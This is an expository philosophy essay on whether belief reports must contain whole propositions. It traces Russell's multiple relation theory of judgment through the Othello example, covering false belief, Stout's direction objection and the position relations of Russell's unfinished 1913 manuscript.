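# Must a belief report contain the whole proposition believed? Russell's relational theory of judgment, its failure, and belief in artificial systems

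## What does it mean to ask whether a belief report contains a whole proposition?

A belief report is a sentence that states what somebody believes, such as "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio". Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what such a sentence describes. They disagree over whether Othello's belief relates him to the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio, or directly to Desdemona, Cassio and the relation of loving.

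The example comes from Bertrand Russell, who took it from Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago persuades Othello that his wife Desdemona loves Cassio, though she does not. Philosophers who use the example treat the characters as real people. Russell discussed the case in his chapter *Truth and Falsehood* (1912). Between 1910 and 1913 he held that believing relates a mind to several separate things, not to a proposition, a view now called the multiple relation theory of judgment. His pupil Ludwig Wittgenstein objected in *Notes on Logic* (1913) that anyone who reports a judgment has to mention "a whole proposition".

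Russell and Wittgenstein were not obviously talking about the same thing. Russell's view is about what happens when somebody believes something, while Wittgenstein's remark, at least on its face, is about the sentences we use to report beliefs. The reader needs a few terms to see how one could bear on the other.

### Propositions and their parts

A proposition is what a person believes or says, and it can be true or false. If Iago says that Desdemona loves Cassio and Othello believes him, then Othello believes the same proposition that Iago says.

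This definition leaves open what sort of thing a proposition is, and writers of the period used the word in different senses. In *The Principles of Mathematics*, Russell (1903) took a proposition to be a complex entity made up of the things a speaker talks about. It contains no words unless the speaker is talking about words, so Desdemona herself would be part of the proposition that she loves Cassio. Wittgenstein in 1913 meant something closer to a sentence in use, together with its sense. Someone grasps this sense, on his account, if she knows how things would be were the proposition true and how they would be were it false. By his 1918 lectures, *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell had also come to call a proposition "just a symbol". A belief report consists of words, so it can contain a shorter sentence but not a complex that has Desdemona herself as a part.

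The constituents of what Othello believes are the things, properties and relations his belief is about: Desdemona, loving and Cassio. Russell's 1912 chapter uses the word slightly more widely and also counts Othello as a constituent of the judging, the event in which he takes part, though not of what he judges. What a belief is about is also different from what a person believes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Propositions*, someone who believes that Ford pardoned Nixon has a belief about Ford and Nixon. She believes the proposition that Ford pardoned Nixon, but her belief is not about that proposition.

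A relation holds, or fails to hold, among things. Loving takes two terms, a lover and somebody loved. Russell pointed out that other relations take more. Three places are involved when York is between London and Edinburgh, and jealousy needs three people. When A wishes B to promote C's marriage with D, the relation has four terms. Many relations also have a direction. Desdemona might love Cassio without Cassio loving her, whereas if she is married to Othello, he is also married to her.

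The form of a proposition is the way its constituents go together. If we change one constituent of "Desdemona loves Cassio" at a time, we can get "Emilia loves Cassio", then "Emilia fears Cassio", then "Emilia fears Iago". The last sentence has none of the original constituents, but all four share a form, which one could write as "something has some relation to something". "Othello is brave" has a different form, since it ascribes a property to one man. On the most natural understanding, the form is how Desdemona, loving and Cassio fit together, not a fourth item beside them.

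### Names, lists and sentences

A speaker uses a name to pick something out and a sentence to say something true or false. In Plato's *Sophist*, a visitor explains to Theaetetus that a string of nouns such as "lion, stag, horse" is not a statement, however long it is, and neither is a string of verbs such as "walks, runs, sleeps". A statement has to combine a noun with a verb, and "a man learns" is about the shortest example. The visitor then offers two sentences about Theaetetus, one that he sits and one that he flies. The second is false, but it still says something about him, whereas "lion, stag, horse" doesn't say anything that could be true or false.

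In the 1918 lectures Russell made the contrast sharper. A name either names something or is a mere noise, whereas a proposition can be true or false to the facts and is still a proposition when it is false. He argued from this that propositions are not names of facts. Suppose that Socrates is dead. Two propositions correspond to this fact, "Socrates is dead", which it makes true, and "Socrates is not dead", which it makes false. A man and his name are not related in two such opposite ways. Russell said that he had never noticed this until Wittgenstein showed it to him. Wittgenstein compared names to points and propositions to arrows, because two arrows can run in the same direction or in opposite directions, while a point has no direction.

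People do sometimes say something true or false with a single word, as when a shepherd shouts "Wolf!" Russell explained this by saying that the surroundings supply what the speaker leaves out, and that the speaker would need a sentence to express the fact in full. So we can't tell whether someone has said something true or false by counting their words.

The list "Desdemona, loving, Cassio" names every constituent of what Othello believes. But someone who reads it aloud has not said that Desdemona loves Cassio, that Cassio loves Desdemona, or that there is no love between them, so her audience has nothing to agree with or deny. *The Principles of Mathematics* makes the same point with the parts A, greater than and B. These parts can form a mere collection, the proposition that A is greater than B, or the proposition that B is greater than A, so someone who knows only the parts does not know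 which of the three she has.

Adding information to the list, such as who does the loving, does not turn it into a proposition, because whatever is added becomes one more entry. Russell tried this with "A differs from B". He added to the list of terms that A is the term the relation runs from and B the term it runs to, and wrote that the result "is still merely a list of terms, not a proposition". Similarly, "Desdemona, lover, loving, beloved, Cassio" has five entries instead of three, but a person who reads it out still says nothing.

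The problem of the unity of the proposition is to explain what makes a proposition more than a list of its constituents. In 1903 Russell answered that the verb unites them. In "Desdemona loves Cassio" the relation actually relates Desdemona to Cassio, while in the list "Desdemona, loving, Cassio" it is just another term. He admitted in the same passage that he could not give a clear account of this difference. False propositions make it harder to give one. Desdemona does not love Cassio, so loving does not in fact relate her to him, yet the proposition that she loves him is as unified as any true one.

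### Three claims in one question

"Must a belief report contain the whole proposition?" can mean at least three things, and a person can answer yes on one reading and no on the others.

The claim about reports is that a belief report must contain a complete sentence, in use, for what the person believes. English grammar supports this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* says that a verb such as "believes" typically takes a that-clause containing a full sentence. "Othello believes Desdemona, loving, Cassio" is not English. The words "in use" rule out mere quotation. If Othello had scratched the words "Desdemona loves Cassio" on a wall, we could report which words he scratched without knowing what they mean, but we cannot understand a report that he believes that Desdemona loves Cassio without knowing what those words mean.

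Some belief reports contain no sentence that states what is believed. The encyclopedia's example is "Jack believes what Jill said", and another is "Othello believes what Iago told him". These examples refute the claim that every belief report must contain the whole proposition believed. The objection is limited, though, because a hearer who has only the second report does not know what Othello believes, and someone will have to use a sentence to tell her. The claim is most plausible for reports that spell the belief out.

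The claim about objects is that a belief is a relation between a believer and an entity, the proposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls this the classical view and traces it to Russell's work of 1903 and to Gottlob Frege, the German logician. There is a good case for it. Galileo believed that the earth moves and so do we, and it is convenient to say that we believe the same thing, though he would have put it as "La terra si muove". But then somebody has to explain what this thing is. Frege took it to be an abstract object outside the mind and outside space and time. Such an object has no effects on anything, so it is difficult to see how anybody could come into contact with it.

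The claim about inner states is that a believer must have an internal state whose parts and order match those of the proposition. Othello's state would need separate parts standing for Desdemona, loving and Cassio, arranged to record who loves whom. The main alternative is dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and on some versions to think and feel, in certain ways. The claim about inner states should not require the believer to be thinking of the proposition at the time. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who believes for most of his life that a certain descendant of Hegel was a native of Louisville, Kentucky, but hardly ever thinks of it. A defender of matching inner states can still say that he has a stored record with the right parts, so the example does not decide between the two views.

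The claim about reports can stand alone. A dispositionalist, for example, thinks that Othello's belief consists in what he does and would do: he asks after the handkerchief he gave his wife, he would take a smile of Cassio's as proof, and he would contradict anyone who called Desdemona faithful. To specify this pattern of conduct, she needs the whole sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio", because the three words as a mere list would fit equally well a husband who thinks that Cassio loves Desdemona and is pestering her. She therefore accepts the claim about reports, but she need not suppose that anything inside Othello has three parts in a certain order, just as someone who needs a numeral to report the temperature need not suppose that the air contains numerals.

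She also doesn't have to believe that propositions exist as entities. In "It is not the case that Desdemona loves Cassio", the words "It is not the case that" need a complete sentence after them, just as "Othello believes that" does, yet a person can use them without relating anybody to anything. So the fact that a phrase needs a sentence to complete it does not show that the phrase expresses a relation to some object. Dispositionalism has plenty of critics, and our theatregoer may be wrong about belief, but her position is consistent, so the claims are distinct.

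Philosophers can accept and reject these claims in other combinations too. If propositions are entities, somebody might name one, and then "Othello believes" followed by the name ought to be a good report with no sentence in it. A philosopher who holds the claim about objects therefore has some reason to doubt the claim about reports. Another philosopher might think that Othello has a sentence-like state in his brain and that there is no abstract entity for him to be related to.

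### Four tests for an analysis of belief

An analysis of belief is an account of what must be the case for a report like the one about Othello to be true. Russell and Wittgenstein proposed requirements that any such account should meet, and four of these requirements have shaped the debate.

An analysis of belief must allow for false belief. Russell made this his first requirement in 1912, and complained that many philosophers had devised theories on which all our thinking ought to have been true. Othello falsely believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, but his belief is as real as any true belief, and he acts on it. The analysis therefore can't require Desdemona's love for Cassio to exist in order for Othello to have the belief. Russell added that the truth of a belief depends on something outside it. A man who believes that Charles I died in his bed believes falsely however vivid his belief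 is, and he could never find that out by inspecting the belief alone.

An analysis must also distinguish beliefs that differ only in the order of their terms. Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, but he might have believed that Cassio loves Desdemona. In *Wittgenstein's Criticism of Russell's Theory of Judgment*, Griffin (1985) calls this the direction problem. It is easy to solve if beliefs have propositions as their objects, since the two beliefs then have different objects. If the objects are only Desdemona, loving and Cassio, they are the same in both cases. According to van der Schaar, in *Russell on Judgment and the Judging Subject*, most of Russell's readers concentrate on this problem and on the unity of what a person judges.

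Wittgenstein demanded that a right theory of judgment make it impossible to judge nonsense such as "this table penholders the book". There is nothing here to believe, because a word for a kind of object stands where a verb should be. By contrast, somebody could believe that Theaetetus flies, even though it is absurd. To meet Wittgenstein's demand, an analysis must leave no room for nonsensical judgments; predicting that nobody will ever in fact make one is not enough.

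Lastly, an analysis has to extend to beliefs containing "not", "if" and "all", which are a large part of what people believe. Othello once believed that Desdemona did not love Cassio. He might believe that if she gave Cassio the handkerchief then she loves him, or that all Venetian wives deceive their husbands. The constituents of these beliefs are much less clear than those of the belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. Desdemona and Cassio are objects Othello can have in mind, but "not" does not seem to be. He can hold the belief with "if" while undecided about both its halves. And he can believe something about all Venetian wives without having heard of most of them.

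Philosophers have applied these tests to two accounts of belief. On the first, Othello is related to one thing, the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio. On the second, a single relation joins Othello to several things: Desdemona, loving and Cassio. There is then no proposition for him to be related to.

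## Why did Russell deny that a belief has a single object?

In 1903 Russell held that judging relates a mind to one thing, a proposition. By 1910 he denied that there is any single thing that a person judges. (He used "judging" and "believing" as synonyms.) The reason he gave was that people have false beliefs, and it is hard to say what the single object of a false belief could be.

### True and false propositions before 1910

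Russell thought that a proposition can contain the thing it is about. In a 1904 letter to Frege, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bertrand Russell* quotes, he wrote that when we say how high Mont Blanc is, the mountain itself is a component of what we assert, "in spite of all of its snowfields". He held that we don't assert a thought, because thoughts are private. In 1903 he also held that anything a person can mention has being, even a chimaera, so false propositions have being as well as true ones.

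Russell's difficulty comes from his view that the verb unifies a proposition by actually relating its terms. On this view, the true proposition that Desdemona loves Othello contains Desdemona, loving and Othello, and the loving relates her to him. But the fact that Desdemona loves Othello consists of the same things related in the same way, so it is hard to see how the proposition differs from the fact.

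The proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio is false. If loving related Desdemona to Cassio, she would love him and the proposition would be true. If loving doesn't relate them, we have only a list of Desdemona, loving and Cassio. So a false proposition would have to be something like a fact that does not obtain, in which loving relates Desdemona to Cassio although she does not love him.

According to Asay's *Russell on Truth*, Russell used the same kind of thing as both the content of a belief and what makes the belief true. Philosophers today commonly say that a belief's content is a proposition and that, if the belief is true, a fact makes it true. On this view, every belief has a content, but only true beliefs have a corresponding fact. Russell noticed this distinction in 1904, but he found it very difficult to see what a proposition could be if it was not the fact itself.

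At first Russell accepted that there are false propositions. In a 1904 series of articles on the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, he argued that every judgment, true or false, has an object outside the mind. He held that the true objects are facts and that the false ones, which he soon called fictions, are just as real. He took truth and falsehood to be properties that cannot be analysed. On this view, some propositions are true and others false, just as some roses are red and others white.

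One of his reasons was that two people can believe the same thing, so there must be a thing they both believe. Another was an argument about "if", which Asay reconstructs. Suppose it is true that Desdemona is faithful and that Iago is lying. Russell would then count "If Desdemona is faithful, Iago is lying" as true, so this judgment has an object. The equivalent judgment, "If Iago is not lying, Desdemona is not faithful", must then have an object too. Both its halves are false, and Russell concluded that false judgments have objects. The argument works only if a compound judgment cannot have an object unless both its halves do, and someone who thinks false judgments have no object has no reason to grant that.

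The comparison with roses also makes it hard to see why anyone should prefer true beliefs to false ones. We don't think a gardener who prefers white roses has made a mistake. Falk (1997), in *The Judger in Russell's Theories of Judgment*, reports that Russell ended up saying that the fault in believing a false proposition is an ethical one. This seems implausible when the false belief comes from misreading a railway timetable.

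Asay adds the case of Vulcan, a planet that astronomers once thought lay between Mercury and the sun. They believed that Vulcan existed, and we believe that it doesn't. On Russell's view each belief must have an object, Vulcan's existence for theirs and Vulcan's non-existence for ours, though only one of these seems to be real.

In 1907 Russell told an Oxford audience that he doubted whether there were any objective fictions. In a paper from the same period he still called the case for them conclusive, but only on the assumption that a belief is a single state of mind with one object, an assumption he gave up.

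### The argument from false belief

Russell set out his new view in "On the Nature of Truth and Falsehood" (*Philosophical Essays*, 1910) and again in *Truth and Falsehood*. In both, he considered two candidates for the single object of a false belief.

Desdemona's love for Cassio cannot be the single object of Othello's belief that she loves him, because there is no such love. If there were, the belief would be true. Similarly, someone who believes that Charles I died in his bed cannot be thinking of the event of Charles's death in his bed, since there was no such event.

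The other candidate is what the words "that Desdemona loves Cassio" appear to stand for. Following Meinong, Russell called such an object an "objective" in the 1910 essay. He objected first that a phrase of the form "that so-and-so" seems incomplete by itself. Unlike the name "Socrates", it seems to need an addition such as "I believe" or "I deny". Russell granted that this is not decisive. His more serious objection was that false beliefs would need false objectives, so there would be falsehoods in the world even if nobody had ever made a mistake, which he found almost incredible. He also complained that the view explains nothing, because we would have to accept as an ultimate fact that some objectives are true and others false.

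Russell rejected the suggestion that true beliefs have a single object and false beliefs have none. He argued that a relation cannot be a relation to nothing, so if believing is a relation to an objective, false beliefs need one as much as true ones do. He also argued that if true and false beliefs differed in structure, a person could find out whether her belief was true just by examining it. That seems too quick, since two things can differ in structure without anyone being able to tell by looking, as a forged banknote may differ from a genuine one in ways its owner cannot detect. But it would still be odd if the structure of Othello's belief depended on what his wife felt.

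Russell's argument that Othello's belief is not a relation to Desdemona's love for Cassio is convincing, because Othello has the belief and the love does not exist. His argument that the belief is not a relation to the object "that Desdemona loves Cassio" is much weaker, and he knew it. In 1912 he called the theory of objective falsehoods "not logically refutable" and said only that we should avoid it if possible. He was therefore choosing between theories by comparing their disadvantages, and had not shown that false propositions are impossible.

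Someone who distinguishes propositions from facts can answer part of the complaint. She can say that the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio is false because no fact corresponds to it. Falsehood is then no more mysterious than on Russell's later theory, which also explains it by the absence of a fact. She can also treat false propositions as things people could mistakenly believe, rather than as mistakes that nobody has made.

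She does have to explain what holds a false proposition together when its relation does not relate its terms. I think this is a harder problem for her than anything in the argument about Othello. Speaks (2007), in *Russell's second thoughts about propositions*, gives this problem and the problem of false propositions as the two main reasons Russell changed his theory.

### One relation with four terms

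Russell avoided this problem by saying that when we judge, truly or falsely, "there is no one thing that we are judging". Othello has several things before his mind: Desdemona, loving and Cassio. None of them is a fiction, and they would be the same things if Desdemona did love Cassio.

So believing, in this case, is a relation with four terms. If B stands for believing, we can write Othello's belief as

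B(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio).

Russell called the first term, the person who believes, the subject, and the other three the objects. No term stands for the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio, and the last three terms are not bracketed together as a single thing.

Russell held that believing is a single relation joining Othello to Desdemona, loving and Cassio together, not a separate relation to each. He compared it with being between, which requires three things. If London and Edinburgh were the only places in the world, no place could be between two others.

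An example from *Philosophical Essays* shows why we cannot always break a relation with many terms into relations with two. Take the claim that A loved B in May. We might try to split it into the claims that A loved B at some time, that A loved somebody in May, and that somebody loved B in May. But all three could be true even if A loved B only in June, as long as A loved C and D loved B in May. To say that A loved B in May, we have to mention A, B and May together.

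When Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, he is conscious of Desdemona, of Cassio and of loving, since Russell thought that nobody could make a judgment without being conscious of each of its constituents. But Othello was also conscious of all three when he believed that Desdemona did not love Cassio, so being conscious of each separately is not enough for the belief. A single relation must also join him to all three.

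Russell used the same idea to explain why jealousy needs three people. Othello is jealous even though Desdemona does not love Cassio, so his jealousy cannot be a relation to her love for Cassio. It can still relate him to Desdemona and Cassio themselves.

### The brick and the cement

In Russell's 1903 account, loving was one constituent of the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio and also united the other two. From 1910 he separated these roles. In Othello's belief, loving is a subordinate relation, which means that it is one of the things judged, and it does not have to relate Desdemona to Cassio. In 1912 Russell compared it to a brick in a structure whose cement is the relation of believing, which joins Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio into one complex whole.

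This allows a false belief to have unity. Othello does believe, so believing relates its four terms whether or not Desdemona loves Cassio.

However, the whole that believing unites includes Othello, so it is the state of affairs of his believing something, not what he believes. Russell has explained how the four things are united in a belief without saying that Desdemona, loving and Cassio form a unit of their own, and he didn't think they needed to. Anyone who thinks that Othello must have something true or false before his mind will say that Russell has explained the wrong unity.

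### When a belief is true

Russell could now define truth without mentioning propositions. A belief is true if its constituents other than the believer form a complex whole by themselves, in the order they have in the belief, and false if they do not.

Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio has three objects: Desdemona, loving and Cassio. If loving related Desdemona to Cassio, the three would form a whole by themselves, Desdemona's love for Cassio, and the belief would be true. No such whole exists, so the belief is false. This explains why the belief is false without requiring a false object.

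Suppose next that Cassio judges that Desdemona loves Othello:

B(Cassio, Desdemona, loving, Othello).

Cassio believes that Desdemona loves Othello. His belief is true because she does love Othello, so there is a whole, Desdemona's love for Othello, made up of the belief's constituents without Cassio. Loving is one of the terms that believing relates in Cassio's belief, but it is the relation that joins Desdemona to Othello in the fact that makes the belief true. Russell remarked that this belief has the same four constituents as Othello's, in a different order. His definition of truth depends on that order, which he attributed to the relation of believing and later found hard to explain.

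Desdemona herself is both a term of Cassio's belief and part of the fact, so the belief can correspond to the fact without a likeness or a mental picture. Falk therefore calls this a non-representational correspondence theory. Strictly speaking, he says, nothing in the mind is true or false. Rather, a person performs the act of judging truly or falsely.

If the account works, it meets the demands Russell made of any theory of truth. Without minds there would be no beliefs, and so nothing true or false. But a mind cannot make its beliefs true, except in cases such as a belief that one will catch a train, where the believer can help bring the event about. Otherwise, truth depends on whether the objects are united in the world, as Desdemona and Othello are by her love.

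Russell also thought he could explain why judgment can go wrong and perception cannot. If he sees a knife to the left of a book, he perceives one complex thing, the knife-to-left-of-book, and he could not perceive it if it did not exist. When he judges that the knife is to the left of the book, he has the knife, the book and the relation before his mind separately, and they may not actually be arranged that way. This contrast depends on his view that perception is never in error, and that in dreams and hallucinations the only mistake is in a judgment we base on what we perceive. Readers who reject that view can still accept his theory of judgment.

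Speaks points out two problems. First, Russell has to deny that there are truths nobody has ever thought of, although it is natural to think there are. He can accept that there are facts nobody has thought of, but on his theory a truth requires somebody to judge it. Second, his theory implies that there is nothing Othello believes, or at least no single thing, although it is natural to infer that there is from "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio." Russell could perhaps say that Othello and Iago "believe the same thing" when believing joins each of them to the same objects in the same order. This would answer his own argument of 1904, but the phrase would then not mean what it appears to mean.

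Russell also did not deal with the argument about "if". In 1910 he worked out the case of "A loves B" and said that the same account would apply to any other judgment with the necessary changes, but he did not say what the changes were. A belief with "if" would need large changes, because neither half of it is available as a single object.

### False propositions or the paradoxes?

The problem of false belief may not have been Russell's only motive. He knew in 1904 that false propositions were a serious difficulty, but accepted them anyway. Some historians connect his change of mind with his work on logic, in which treating propositions as entities threatened to produce contradictions.

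The simplest of these contradictions comes from a man who says "I am lying". If we take him to mean that there is a false proposition that he is asserting, his own statement seems to be one of the propositions he is talking about. It is then true if it is false, and false if it is true. Russell and the mathematician A. N. Whitehead dealt with this in *Principia mathematica* (first volume 1910) by dividing propositions into orders. A proposition about all propositions of one order belongs to a higher order, and "false" has a different sense at each order. So when the man says that he is asserting a false proposition of the first order, his statement is of the second order. It is therefore not one of the propositions he is talking about, and the contradiction disappears.

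If propositions are simply entities, some true and some false, it looks arbitrary to divide them into orders and forbid anyone to speak about all of them. Russell's definition of truth suggests a reason for the division. Othello's belief would be true if there were one complex, Desdemona's love for Cassio. No single complex of this kind could make it true that everything Iago says is false, because that depends on the truth or falsehood of each thing he says. So we can see why "true" should mean something different when we apply it to a general statement about other statements.

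Landini (1991), in *A New Interpretation of Russell's Multiple-Relation Theory of Judgment*, argues that Russell reached his explanation of the orders through his view of judgment. He reads the theory of judgment as an application of Russell's 1905 theory of descriptions, on which a phrase such as "the present King of France" does not name anything. Someone who uses the phrase in a sentence claims that exactly one thing is King of France and says something about that thing, so we can understand the sentence although France has no king. Landini suggests that Russell treated "that Desdemona loves Cassio" as a disguised description of a complex, which we can understand even if there is no such complex. This fits Russell's remark in 1910 that such phrases are incomplete, and Falk also sees a similarity between the theories of judgment and descriptions.

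Graham Stevens disagrees with Landini about part of this history. According to a review of his book *The Russellian Origins of Analytical Philosophy*, Stevens denies that Russell clearly distinguished paradoxes about classes from paradoxes about notions such as truth and naming. *Principia mathematica* gives him some support, because Russell and Whitehead list the liar together with the class of all classes that are not members of themselves and trace them to the same kind of mistake. However, Russell might have seen a difference between the two kinds of paradox and still thought they had a common cause. The reviewer also says that Russell held a multiple relation theory by 1908 or earlier, which would place his change of mind in the years when he was working on the paradoxes.

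The dates make it plausible that the paradoxes gave Russell a reason to drop propositions when he did. But he does not use the paradoxes in the argument of the 1910 essay or in the 1912 chapter, and his doubts about objective fictions make sense without them. Both motives probably mattered. If Landini is right, then without the multiple relation theory Russell would need a new explanation of why propositions come in orders, as well as a new account of false belief.

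## How does the theory tell "Desdemona loves Cassio" from "Cassio loves Desdemona"?

On the multiple relation theory, Othello is related to the same three things, Desdemona, loving and Cassio, whether he believes that Desdemona loves Cassio or that Cassio loves Desdemona. Griffin calls the problem of telling these beliefs apart the narrow direction problem, to distinguish it from a wider problem about nonsensical beliefs.

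Griffin points out that Russell's theory relates the objects of Othello's belief (Desdemona, loving and Cassio) only to Othello, not to one another. This is a problem for the natural explanation of how the two beliefs differ, which is that the objects are arranged differently in each.

The notation makes the problem look easier than it is. We can write the two beliefs as

B(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio)

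B(Othello, Cassio, loving, Desdemona).

These formulas differ in the written order of the names. Russell still has to say what difference in Othello's believing the difference in order represents.

Russell also has to match each belief with the right fact. Landini thinks this was his only real difficulty. Russell always assumed that Desdemona's love for Cassio and Cassio's love for Desdemona would be different complexes with the same constituents, so he could say that the two beliefs are different complexes too. He still needed a definition of truth on which Desdemona's love for Cassio would make true the belief that she loves him, rather than the belief that he loves her. Landini is correct that Russell could assert that the beliefs differ in structure. But until somebody says what that difference is, we can't say which fact goes with which belief, so it is hard to separate the task of distinguishing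 the beliefs from the task of matching them with facts.

### Loving that runs from Desdemona to Cassio

Russell gave his first answer in 1910, in *Philosophical Essays*. When someone judges that A loves B, he wrote, love must be before the mind "as proceeding from A to B rather than from B to A". He called the direction of a relation its "sense". The judgment is true if there is a complex in which love relates A and B with the same sense as in the judgment.

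When Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio, he has loving before his mind as running from Desdemona to Cassio. If she did love Cassio, there would be a fact in which loving runs the same way, and that fact would make his belief true. It would not make true the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona, in which loving runs from Cassio to Desdemona.

The philosopher G. F. Stout objected to this in a 1911 paper. According to Griffin, Stout's point was that a relation has a direction from one term to another only when it actually relates them. Suppose Othello is wondering whether love ever lasts. The loving he thinks about has no lover and no beloved, so it has no direction. Loving is supposed to be an object of his belief about Desdemona in the same way. If it has no direction there either, believing that Desdemona loves Cassio is again the same as believing that Cassio loves Desdemona. If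 it does run from Desdemona to Cassio, it must actually relate her to him. Then either she loves him and Othello's belief is true, or the belief contains a non-existent love, the kind of object Russell had introduced the theory to avoid.

Russell might answer that Othello only thinks of loving as running from Desdemona to Cassio, and that it need not actually run that way. But thinking of loving as running from her to him is just thinking of her as loving him, which is what Russell was trying to explain.

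The theory can't distinguish the two beliefs by treating loving and being loved by as different relations and putting one in each belief. Someone who knows only that a belief is about Desdemona, loving and Cassio can't tell which person is the lover, and he still can't if "loving" is replaced with "being loved by".

Russell (1911) accepted the main point in a letter to Stout, which the Russell Archives list as *BRACERS Record Detail for 135571*. He said that it had already occurred to him and that "a slight re-wording" would meet it. He now thought that the only relation in a complex that can have a sense is the one that relates the complex's terms. In Othello's belief that relation is believing, so any direction the belief has must belong to believing, not to loving.

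Landini gives a different order, in which Stout objected first and Russell replied with the 1910 essay. The letter fits Griffin's order better, because in it Russell was commenting on Stout's 1911 paper and described the rule about sense as something he had only just noticed. Stout could still have raised the problem with Russell before 1910.

### The order in judging

In *Truth and Falsehood*, Russell therefore attributed the direction to judging, which he said puts its objects in a certain "order". When Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, the order is Desdemona, loving, Cassio, and the judgment is true if loving unites the two people in the same order.

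This improves on the 1910 answer. Emilia might introduce Desdemona to Cassio, or Cassio to Desdemona. These introductions involve the same three people, but they can differ even if Desdemona and Cassio have had no earlier contact. In the same way, believing might take Desdemona and Cassio in different orders even if neither loves the other. Russell can therefore say that the two beliefs differ without bringing back the false fact.

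According to Griffin, Stout objected that if the relation of believing puts the objects in order, the believer must be aware of that relation whenever he believes anything. Griffin replies that this does not follow, since a person can notice that two things differ without noticing what makes them differ. C. D. Broad also criticized this part of Stout's paper, writing in *Critical notice of Stout's Studies in philosophy and psychology* that the objection seemed to rest on "a complete misunderstanding" of Russell.

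A better objection is that Russell has not explained why an order in judging should stand for an order in loving. He said he was speaking metaphorically when he wrote that judging puts its objects in order. English indicates this order by the order of the words, and an inflected language such as Latin does so by case endings. "Desdemona Cassium amat" and "Cassium Desdemona amat" both mean that Desdemona loves Cassio, so the order Russell has in mind can't be the order of the names. We need to know what it is for a fact to have its terms in an order.

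Suppose Desdemona did love Cassio. We could report this as "Desdemona loves Cassio", which mentions her first, or as "Cassio is loved by Desdemona", which mentions him first. Both sentences report the same fact, and nothing in that fact seems to make either person the first term.

We could adopt the rule that the person whom judging puts first is the lover. Then the belief

B(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio)

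is true if Desdemona loves Cassio. But we could also adopt the rule that the person whom judging puts first is the beloved. Then the same belief, with its objects in the same order, is true if Cassio loves Desdemona. The order therefore doesn't determine what Othello believes unless something else determines which rule applies.

In an English sentence, the verb and the order of the names show who loves whom. By convention, the lover's name goes before "loves" and the beloved's name goes before "is loved by". But on Russell's theory, Othello's belief contains the relation of loving itself, not an English verb, so Russell cannot appeal to a grammatical convention.

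Perhaps the relation has a direction of its own. If *loving* by its nature starts from the lover, and *being loved by* starts from the beloved, then the fact that Desdemona loves Cassio has a first term after all, and "in the same order" means something. But *loving* and *being loved by* are then two relations, so Desdemona's loving Cassio and Cassio's being loved by Desdemona would appear to be two facts. It is hard to believe that Desdemona brought about two facts by falling in love once. Someone who accepts this consequence can keep most of the 1912 answer. They must also explain why the person whom judging puts first goes with the start of *loving* rather than its end, but they could take that to be part of what judging is.

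Russell did not accept the consequence. In 1913 he worked on a book, *Theory of Knowledge*, which he never finished and which was not published in full until 1984. *Mapping the Understanding Complex in Russell's Theory of Knowledge* (Perovic 2016) quotes him as saying there that relations are not like goods trucks, with a hook in front and an eye behind, and that "before" and "after" differ only in language. Landini quotes his conclusion that in a complex with two terms "there is no essential order as between the terms". On this view, the order comes from the words or symbols we use for the complex.

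Russell gave another reason for changing his mind. He had thought that the sense of a relation such as understanding would put its objects in the right order, but now he argued that thinking cannot unite two things by a relation. If A and B are similar, they are already united, and if they are not, "no amount of thinking can force them to be united". This is true, but it is a weaker reason than the one about order. In 1912 Russell had said only that believing unites Desdemona and Cassio with Othello, and he could still say that without claiming that it makes her love Cassio. The argument does show that putting her first in a belief does not amount to taking her to be the lover.

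### Positions in a complex

In the manuscript, Russell looked for a way to describe the complex that would make Othello's belief true, and no longer for a direction or an order. The description would mention Desdemona's part in the complex and Cassio's part separately.

Russell first separated the relations that raise the direction problem from those that do not. If A is similar to B, then B is similar to A, so the order of the terms makes no difference. If Cassio is a member of the class of Florentines, we cannot exchange the terms, because it is nonsense to say that the class of Florentines is a member of Cassio. In both cases the constituents could form only one complex. With loving they could form two, since Desdemona might love Cassio or he might love her. Russell called complexes of this sort permutative, because exchanging two of their terms gives a different possible complex, and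 the narrow direction problem arises only for them.

By this point Russell had also made the logical form of what is judged another object of the judgment, probably to exclude nonsense. But adding the form does not distinguish Othello's two possible beliefs, because both have the same form, "something has some relation to something."

For the troublesome cases Russell introduced position relations. These hold between a thing and a complex of which it is a constituent. Loving determines two of them. Griffin writes them as P₁ and P₂, and we can call them having the lover's position and having the beloved's position. In the complex that is Desdemona's love for Othello, she has the lover's position and he has the beloved's. If γ stands for a complex, what Othello believes about Desdemona and Cassio becomes:

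There is a complex γ such that Desdemona has P₁ to γ and Cassio has P₂ to γ.

If he believed that Cassio loves Desdemona, he would believe that there is a complex to which Cassio has P₁ and Desdemona has P₂.

The numbers in P₁ and P₂ are only labels and do not put the positions in order. So "Desdemona loves Cassio" and "Cassio is loved by Desdemona" no longer cause difficulty, since Desdemona has the lover's position in both. Perovic warns against imagining positions as empty slots that people fill. When A is similar to B, both have the same position in the complex, which would be puzzling if a position were a slot with room for only one. Russell meant only that A and B have the same relation to the complex of their similarity.

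P₁ is itself a relation between two terms, but Russell held that it does not raise the direction problem again, because its terms cannot be exchanged. P₁ relates Desdemona to a complex in which she has the lover's position, and a complex cannot have that position in Desdemona. The complex that consists of Desdemona's having P₁ to γ is therefore not permutative, so naming its constituents is enough to determine which complex we mean.

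This solution is ingenious, and Griffin admires it, but it changes the theory a great deal. Griffin notes that Russell came to think he could specify the complex without mentioning loving, because P₁ and P₂ already determine which relation is involved. Loving was a constituent of Othello's belief in the 1912 theory, but it would no longer be one. If Russell kept his rule that we must be conscious of every constituent of a judgment, Othello would now have to be conscious of the two position relations, which few people would say they had ever noticed.

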